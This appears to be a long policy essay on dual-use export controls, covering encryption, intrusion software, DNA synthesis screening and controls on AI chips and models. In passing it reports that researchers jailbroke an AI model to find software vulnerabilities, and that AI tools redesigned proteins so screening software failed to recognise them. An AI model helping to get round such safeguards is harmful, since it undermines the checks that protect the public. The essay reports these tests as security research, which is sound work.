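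The US government relaxed most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. The controls may have made it easier for American intelligence to intercept communications for several more years, since many people use whatever security comes with their software. But in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using old, weak "export-grade" keys because many websites still supported them, which put Americans at risk too.

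Publicly available software is normally outside American export rules, but according to BIS's guide, some encryption software is still subject to them unless its source code meets certain conditions.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. Britain proposed the control after activists found that European companies were selling such tools to repressive governments.

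The drafters tried to spare ordinary security work by controlling the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, rather than the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher who reports a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it. That explanation could count as controlled technology, so a rule meant to stop spyware sales could also require the researcher to get a licence before reporting the flaw.

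In May 2015, BIS published a draft rule to implement Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software, with few licence exceptions. It drew more than 260 comments, almost all hostile. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to go on sharing information about security flaws. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications. BIS dropped the draft, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the controls.

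In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States put its version of the controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The delay was partly useful because security researchers got the exemption they needed, but it would have been easier to consult them before 2013.

It is much less clear that the control reduced spyware. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the next year, after leaked company emails had exposed its customers. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, the spyware that several governments used against journalists and opponents. A licence requirement allows a government to refuse an export but does not make it do so. The EU is now reviewing its own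 cyber-surveillance rule as part of an evaluation of the 2021 regulation. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran until 15 October 2026.

### J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasmas (electrically charged gases), worked on a US Air Force contract to use plasma to steer drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the work. In 2006 he took project documents to China despite a warning from the university's export control officer, and had a sensitive paper emailed to him there through a Chinese professor's account.

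A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. The data were on the Munitions List, so he had broken the State Department's rules rather than the less strict BIS rules. He argued that the research was at too early a stage to count as a weapon and that he had not known the rules covered it. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew his data were on the list.

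Roth's case frightened many scientists, but it is a poor guide to ordinary university research. His contract was military and restricted who could see the data, so the exemption for fundamental research did not help him. The harder cases involve scientists who accept small industrial grants without noticing a clause that restricts publication. A university office that reads contracts probably helps these scientists more than the fear of prison does.

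### The 2018 law on emerging technologies

In August 2018 President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 ordered the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, robotics, quantum technology and advanced materials.

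The resulting list was short and included software for running DNA assembly machines and for automatically analysing satellite images, some semiconductor materials, and single-use chambers for growing cells. Members of the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to many of these controls. In 2021 a commission that advises Congress on China complained that the Commerce Department had failed to do what the law required and had not identified any foundational technologies. BIS stopped distinguishing emerging from foundational technologies in 2022.

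The law explains part of the caution. Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research and whether it would work, and they had to invite public comments. These requirements are sensible, but together they make it hard to control a technology whose uses nobody knows yet. Tucker's framework has the same problem with immature technologies. Companies also lobbied hard against broad controls, with good reason, since a licence requirement for "artificial intelligence" in 2018 would have covered translation apps and spam filters.

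Officials who wanted to move quickly used powers other than section 1758. The January 2025 rule on biotechnology instruments relies on the Act's general sections. It took effect on the day BIS published it, and BIS invited comments only afterwards. BIS reasoned that cytometers produce large amounts of good data about cells, that someone could train AI systems on those data, and that those systems might help an adversary to enhance soldiers' performance, connect brains to machines or possibly develop biological weapons. Each step is plausible, but the same reasoning could justify controls on most good laboratory equipment.

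BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences and around 580 hours of paperwork a year, or half an hour for each application. The paperwork estimate leaves out legal advice, waiting time and sales that companies never attempt. It is also uncertain how long the rule can keep these instruments from China, because the United States acted alone and the American company Cytek, a major maker of spectral cytometers, has a factory in Wuxi, China.

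Trade politics now also affects licensing. In September 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The truce did not reduce whatever risk those subsidiaries posed. SIPRI warns that governments' growing use of export controls as "offensive economic tools" could divert attention from stopping the spread of weapons. In November 2026 BIS tightened controls on computing with a rule on foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips.

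### How the lists treat nanotechnology

No export list has a category for nanotechnology. The lists describe what an item does, and its size matters only if it affects performance. For example, they cover equipment for printing chip features of 45 nanometres or less. A carbon nanotube fibre would need a licence if it met the strength and stiffness values that the lists set for any carbon fibre.

Export controls might or might not cover the nanoscale gas sensor discussed earlier, depending on how it is built and what it can detect. The Australia Group controls monitoring systems that run continuously and can detect chemical warfare agents, or the listed ingredients for them, at concentrations below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. A chip that warns workers about carbon monoxide would not be controlled, but a system built around a much more sensitive chip might be, even if its only customer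 was a pesticide factory.

The 2018 American consultation came closer to naming nanotechnology. Its examples included "nanobiology", molecular robotics, microdrones and "smart dust" (tiny scattered sensors), which resemble several of the items Altmann wanted to ban in 2005. BIS has not added any of them to its list as a separate category. Controlling products by performance is more practical than controlling them by size, because a size limit would also cover sunscreen. But performance-based controls leave gaps until someone knows which kinds of performance matter.

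### Costs and effects

More studies measure what export controls cost exporters than how they affect their targets, because companies publish accounts and weapons programmes do not. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies estimated that US export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Most of the loss came from sales to friendly countries, whose buyers had to go through the same paperwork or bought elsewhere to avoid it. These figures are rough because the panel had to guess how much companies would have sold without the controls.

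In a better-designed 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% compared with those of similar companies, a total loss of some $130 billion in market value. Their revenue and employment also fell, and the researchers found little sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the companies may find new customers over a longer period. The study also did not estimate the value of any gain in security.

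Russia is the largest recent test of how export controls affect a target country. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russian imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia could still buy the parts, but it got fewer for the same money. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold to other countries.

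These results are hard to apply to other controls. Russia was at war, willing to pay almost anything, and needed ordinary chips that many countries make. A small weapons programme seeking a rare machine that only three manufacturers make is in a much weaker position. Controls can also push a target to develop its own version, which may take years to show up in the data. The available figures probably miss some successes, because nobody records the buyers who give up after a first refusal, and they probably miss the best-hidden failures too.

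## How DNA suppliers check orders and customers

Export licences do not stop people from buying what they need in their own country. Since the 2000s, many suppliers of synthetic DNA have tried to address this by checking orders and customers before making anything, wherever the buyer lives, although no law required it. In November 2026 the US government issued a policy that will make such checks a condition of selling to federally funded scientists. Several suppliers want Congress to require the checks for every sale.

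A scientist who wants a gene pastes its sequence, the string of letters that represents its DNA, into a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. Public databases already hold the sequences of many dangerous viruses, but most laboratories leave the chemistry of making DNA to specialist companies. The supplier can therefore see what a customer wants before making it.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with the poliovirus that Eckard Wimmer's team synthesised in 2002. Building a virus from DNA still takes considerable skill, so a supplier's refusal to fill an order is one of several obstacles.

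### What a careful supplier does

Suppose the university team studying the pig vaccine orders one gene of classical swine fever virus, because it needs a viral protein for a blood test. A careful supplier goes through five steps:

1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The gene matches a virus on the US list of select agents, so the software flags it as a "sequence of concern".
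2. A biologist on the staff examines the match. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so some flagged orders are false alarms.
3. The supplier checks the customer. It confirms that the scientist works at the university, that the university does this kind of research and that the stated purpose makes sense. If the order is going abroad, it may also need an export licence.
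4. The supplier makes the DNA, asks more questions or refuses. In the United States it can report a suspicious order to the FBI.
5. It keeps a record of the order and the customer.

The third step is the hardest to standardise. A two-person start-up with no publications may be as legitimate as a university virologist but is harder to verify. Jason Gammack, who runs the American supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that these decisions can involve subjective judgement, and he wants standards that an auditor could check.

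Order records help investigators trace a dangerous order that nobody noticed at the time, and may deter people who know they could be traced. But unreleased sequences can be worth a great deal to a drug company, so a supplier that stores years of orders has to protect them from thieves.

### The industry's own protocol

In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA online to show how little some suppliers checked. Epstein and colleagues write that private developers were by then producing screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

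The industry argued about how thorough the checks should be. In 2009 one trade association drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious orders, while two large suppliers proposed a faster and cheaper automated system. Critics objected to leaving the decision to software. Later that year five leading suppliers, including those two, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a protocol that kept human review. Members promised to screen the full sequence of every gene order, check every customer and keep records for at least eight years.

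The consortium's scheme is voluntary, and it says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own estimate, and the consortium has used much the same figure for more than a decade while the market has changed. The figure also measures capacity rather than the number of companies, so dozens of small suppliers could make up the remaining 20%.

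The US health department published guidance for suppliers in October 2010, after the consortium had started, but it covered only double-stranded DNA. The revised version, in the Federal Register (2023), remained voluntary but covers all synthetic DNA and RNA, partly because laboratories can now easily convert one into the other. It also lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of the sequence) to 50, after a transition period. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, the guidance calls for suppliers and resellers to verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, and for all parties to record transfers.

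### How well screening worked in tests

In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the FBI's knowledge, ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including consortium members, shipped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites the test in arguing for a law. The testers were experts looking for weaknesses, so the result does not show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. But it does suggest that consortium membership did not guarantee that a supplier would catch a dangerous order.

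A team led by Microsoft tested screening software and reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise the DNA for them. The team warned the software's developers before publishing, and after updates the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been harmful.

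*Science* also let the team withhold some of its data and methods. A biosecurity organisation in Geneva, IBBIS, decides which researchers may see them. Editors had no such arrangement when they considered redacting the bird flu papers in 2011.

Gammack argues that screening will have to predict what a sequence does instead of only checking what it resembles. But a prediction is easier to dispute than a match with a list, as is also the case when classifying research.

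### From guidance to a funding condition

In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that attached a condition to federal life-science funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers would declare their own compliance.

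Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nine days later, in an executive order on biological research, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is dated 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it a workable system for federally funded science. It divides the work as follows:

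- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the screening standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests screening systems and suppliers.
- The health department, with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of approved "Adherent Suppliers".
- Those suppliers run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a system that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
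- Scientists with federal life-science funding buy only from the approved suppliers.

The main improvement is that NIST will test compliance instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* also notes. The length threshold exempts the strands of about 20 nucleotides that laboratories constantly order to copy or detect DNA. The penalties for buying from a noncompliant supplier resemble those in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research.

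The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy will not be in full force until October 2027. NIST has to write standards and test the systems before then, but the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. The bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the funding is certain, according to a *Science* report relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). If NIST falls behind, universities could be required to buy from approved suppliers before there are enough of them.

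Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the scientists who tested the 38 suppliers, welcomed the policy but thinks that some key terms are vague and that the length threshold leaves a gap. He also expects the policy to give biosafety officers much more work.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. Under the 2024 framework, the manufacturer was supposed to check who was buying the machine. The Center for Health Security (2024) also advised manufacturers to track machines that changed hands, and to sell the special chemicals the machines need only to legitimate users. That would have extended the checks to some machines already in laboratories, if only the manufacturer could supply the chemicals.

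The 2026 policy requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use. This resembles order screening more than a single check at the time of sale does, because it also covers whoever uses the machine years later.

The policy applies only to new synthesisers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that many older ones are already in use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, and a laboratory has little reason to give up a synthesiser that works.

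### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, five months before the new policy, scientists, technology executives and former officials published an open letter asking US legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, as the main organisers.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) had an unusual set of signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, as well as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Esvelt, Endy and the Nobel laureate David Baker also signed, as did the heads of Ansa and of Twist Bioscience, another large supplier, and the chair of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

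According to the letter, AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the *Fortune* story *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, presented the letter as a warning that AI was making bioweapons too easy to create. The letter was more cautious, calling the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and saying that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI. That caution probably helps explain why Kapoor and Altman could both sign it.

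### What Congress has done

Neither chamber has passed a bill that would do what the letter asked. Three relevant bills were pending in early December 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, introduced 29 January | Have the Commerce Department write binding security rules for DNA synthesis | In a Senate committee |
| H.R. 3029 | Have NIST help to develop voluntary screening standards, with $5 million a year for 2027–2031 | Passed the House on 20 July; in a Senate committee |
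| H.R. 10197, introduced 31 August | Improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | In a House committee |

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers and test those suppliers with audits and mock attacks, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

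H.R. 3029, the bill that got furthest, imposes no duties. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* praises it for improving security "without new federal mandates". The bill could still be useful because the November policy relies on NIST, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the money for NIST among the bill's provisions. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately.

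All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill early in the next Congress. The combined bill would cover all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules.

### Should screening be a legal duty?

Under the voluntary system, suppliers agreed on a screening protocol before the government had issued any guidance, and they changed it without waiting for legislation. Their experience also showed officials that a company can screen orders and stay in business.

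Screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. Gammack says that it costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a company that does not screen. Free screening software has reduced part of the cost, but someone still has to examine the flagged orders. Because synthetic DNA has become much cheaper and biologists' time has not, the checks can also take up a larger share of the price.

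The November policy only partly solves this problem. A company with many university customers now has a strong reason to screen, and may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private firms has no such reason. NTI adds that a later administration could revise the policy.

Large suppliers would also benefit commercially from a law, since they already pay for screening and their less careful rivals do not. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to be careful about who writes the details. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, among the main policy challenges. *Competitive Compliance* (AEI, 2026), which draws on interviews with suppliers, argues that uniform standards would prevent capture. That seems more likely if the standards specify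 what a system must detect rather than which product to use, since a small company could then use any system that passed the test.

Suppliers disagree less than expected about whether to have a law, but state laws are more contentious. The open letter encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing guidelines to avoid a patchwork. Gammack signed it, but warns that state rules such as those proposed in California's Assembly Bill 1864 would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. A single federal law would be simpler for everyone, though states may reasonably grow impatient waiting for one.

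Neither a law nor a funding rule would affect every route to a dangerous microbe. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose four targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. DNA should stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. A malicious buyer should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax. The last target conflicts somewhat with a public list of approved suppliers, but scientists need such a list to follow the November policy.

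### Rules outside the United States

Under voluntary screening guidance that Britain published in October 2024, suppliers should check orders and customers, and buyers should choose suppliers that do. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of sequences of concern and of benchtop machines to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on the text before it becomes law.

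Common rules matter because DNA is light, valuable and easy to post. Hopkins suggests that American requirements could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers. The November policy gives them that incentive only for sales to federally funded laboratories. A law like S. 3741 would extend the incentive to the whole American market, but a supplier with no American customers could still ignore both the policy and the law.

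## How dual-use controls are being applied to AI models

Several of the executives who signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening sell language models, which are also a dual-use technology. A model that helps a hospital repair its software can also help a criminal break into it. Governments, researchers and companies have mostly responded by borrowing older controls, including the life-science definition of dangerous research, codes of conduct and export licences.

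### When a language model counts as dual-use

Language models have both civilian and military uses, but it is less obvious that they fit the life-science category of dual use research of concern (DURC). In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) argued that they do, and adapted the seven effects on the NSABB's list to AI. In their version, making a pathogen more harmful became helping people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks; defeating a vaccine became outpacing the tools that detect fake content; and changing which species a microbe can infect became making attacks cheap enough for many more people to attempt.

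The last comparison is strained, but the bigger problem is that Grinbaum and Adomaitis applied the list to the whole field and concluded that language model research in general counts as DURC. The category was meant to pick out a few experiments from thousands. If it covers every language model, it cannot help an official decide which ones to examine first.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also saw that the usual means of enforcement would be missing, because American DURC rules work through public grants and private companies pay for most large models. The benefits of a general model are also hard to weigh, because developers do not build it to solve any particular problem. They recommended standard tests for deliberate abuse and independent testers to look for accidental harm, with the results published alongside the model.

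President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), worked in many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

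Nobody can measure those abilities before training a model, so the order set a provisional threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because biological models are much smaller. The reports had to cover safety tests and how the company protected its model from theft.

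A computing threshold has the same strengths and weaknesses as a list of pathogens. A company can count operations in advance, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

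### Designing an organism and making one

The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology research treats computer work differently from laboratory work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes the main passage. The federal government may fund purely computational research, including software that designs new agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign organisation on an official list. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computationally designed agent, and the agent would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research.

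A federally funded team could therefore train a model that suggests changes to a virus. If the team also proposed to make one of the altered viruses, its scientists would need to complete the same attestation and review as anyone else. The exemption would not apply if the team did only the computing but worked with a listed foreign institute.

Drawing the line at laboratory work is sensible, since a design on a computer cannot infect anybody and vaccine designers use the same software. But people can copy a design, and a privately funded laboratory could make it without asking the government. The policy is also inconsistent, because reviewers consider the harm from spreading information when they judge a laboratory experiment, yet a team may use federal money to produce similar information on a computer. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would have the next chance to stop a dangerous design, but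 AI-designed proteins have already got past some of their screening software in tests. For now, the White House science office is only required to convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

### Restricting the data that models learn from

Bloomfield and colleagues want to act earlier, by limiting access to some of the data used to train biological models. They cite two models, the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2, whose developers deliberately left out viral data. Both did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about those viruses improved.

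They propose five levels of control:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider logs and monitors |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
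| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular project, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Changes that make a possible pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance, inside a similar system |

In the secure systems, scientists bring their software to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as grant holders. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it, and the restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

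The proposal's main weakness is that it covers only new data. Viral sequences that are already public, including the kind that improved Evo 2, would stay public, so the controls could slow future progress but not stop models from learning from existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave, which are expensive to produce, to matter more than sequences, but they concede that this is an assumption. Some models already predict well from sequences alone, and if that continues, the levels would need revising.

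The secure systems would also need enough computing power to train AI models, which small laboratories could not afford without public money. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since data crosses borders instantly. Somebody would then have to vet scientists in poor countries where outbreaks often begin. Nobody solved that problem when officials considered redacting the bird flu papers.

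### Company rules on military use

AI companies' usage rules work like codes of conduct, and the companies can rewrite them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It continued to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In February 2025 it removed the list of excluded uses, and two senior executives wrote that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy a year earlier.

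Google could drop its voluntary promise whenever it wanted. Its rival Anthropic wrote its limits into contracts, which led to a dispute with its largest government customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the rules for the Department of War allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and assist offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

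In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department change suppliers.

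Defense officials objected to a company deciding what the armed forces could do within the law. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if the company did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

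Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The company sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government's lawyers had conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the department was running it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They were left arguing that officials could not trust a company that had become so hostile in public. Lin added that the department could buy its AI from any supplier.

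On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, reasoning that concern about judges interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a military conflict outweighed one company's financial losses, MeriTalk reported.

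Neither court decided whether an army should use Claude in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's rules led to the department losing Claude, but it had other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems within about a day of the ban, and said that the agreement contained similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. Anthropic's rules were also purely contractual. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used its model, so it might never have learned of a violation.

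### Controls on chips

The United States has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The main test is a chip's "total processing performance":

performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip with a score of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest entry on the control list. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Officials used to presume that they would refuse such sales to China, but in January 2026 BIS began to judge applications for chips at roughly this level case by case, with conditions such as limits on volume. Officials still presume that they will refuse sales of more powerful chips. After this change, China's government discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, to create demand for Chinese chips.

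Export controls suit chips better than any other part of AI, because chips are physical goods from a few factories and their speed is easy to measure. Whether the controls have worked is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This growth shows that the models are popular with customers who choose partly on price, but not how capable they would have been with unlimited American chips. The strongest American models are still some months ahead.

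### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The "diffusion rule" that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled models as well as chips, requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run it. The rule covered only weights that companies kept private, according to an article on open models in Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

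On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and controlled the use of two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. The department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

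The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

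The June order extended the idea of a deemed export, which normally covers learning how to build a controlled item but not using it, by requiring a licence merely to use the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that the legal basis is uncertain because the user never receives the model itself. In 2009 BIS had advised that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic complied and then negotiated, so no court ruled on the question. The Dutch appeal court likewise left open whether publishing is an export, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

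### A voluntary framework or a licence

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for checking advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the National Security Agency runs classified tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The tests measure what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than the 2023 computing threshold. Under its own terms, the executive order cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

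On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because any developer thinking of declining a "voluntary" request has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is liberal, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). An opposing argument is that a company can still legally refuse, and an article on the order in Just Security adds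 that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute. But the June directive relied on export control law, which gives officials power to stop transactions, so a developer could not be confident of winning in court.

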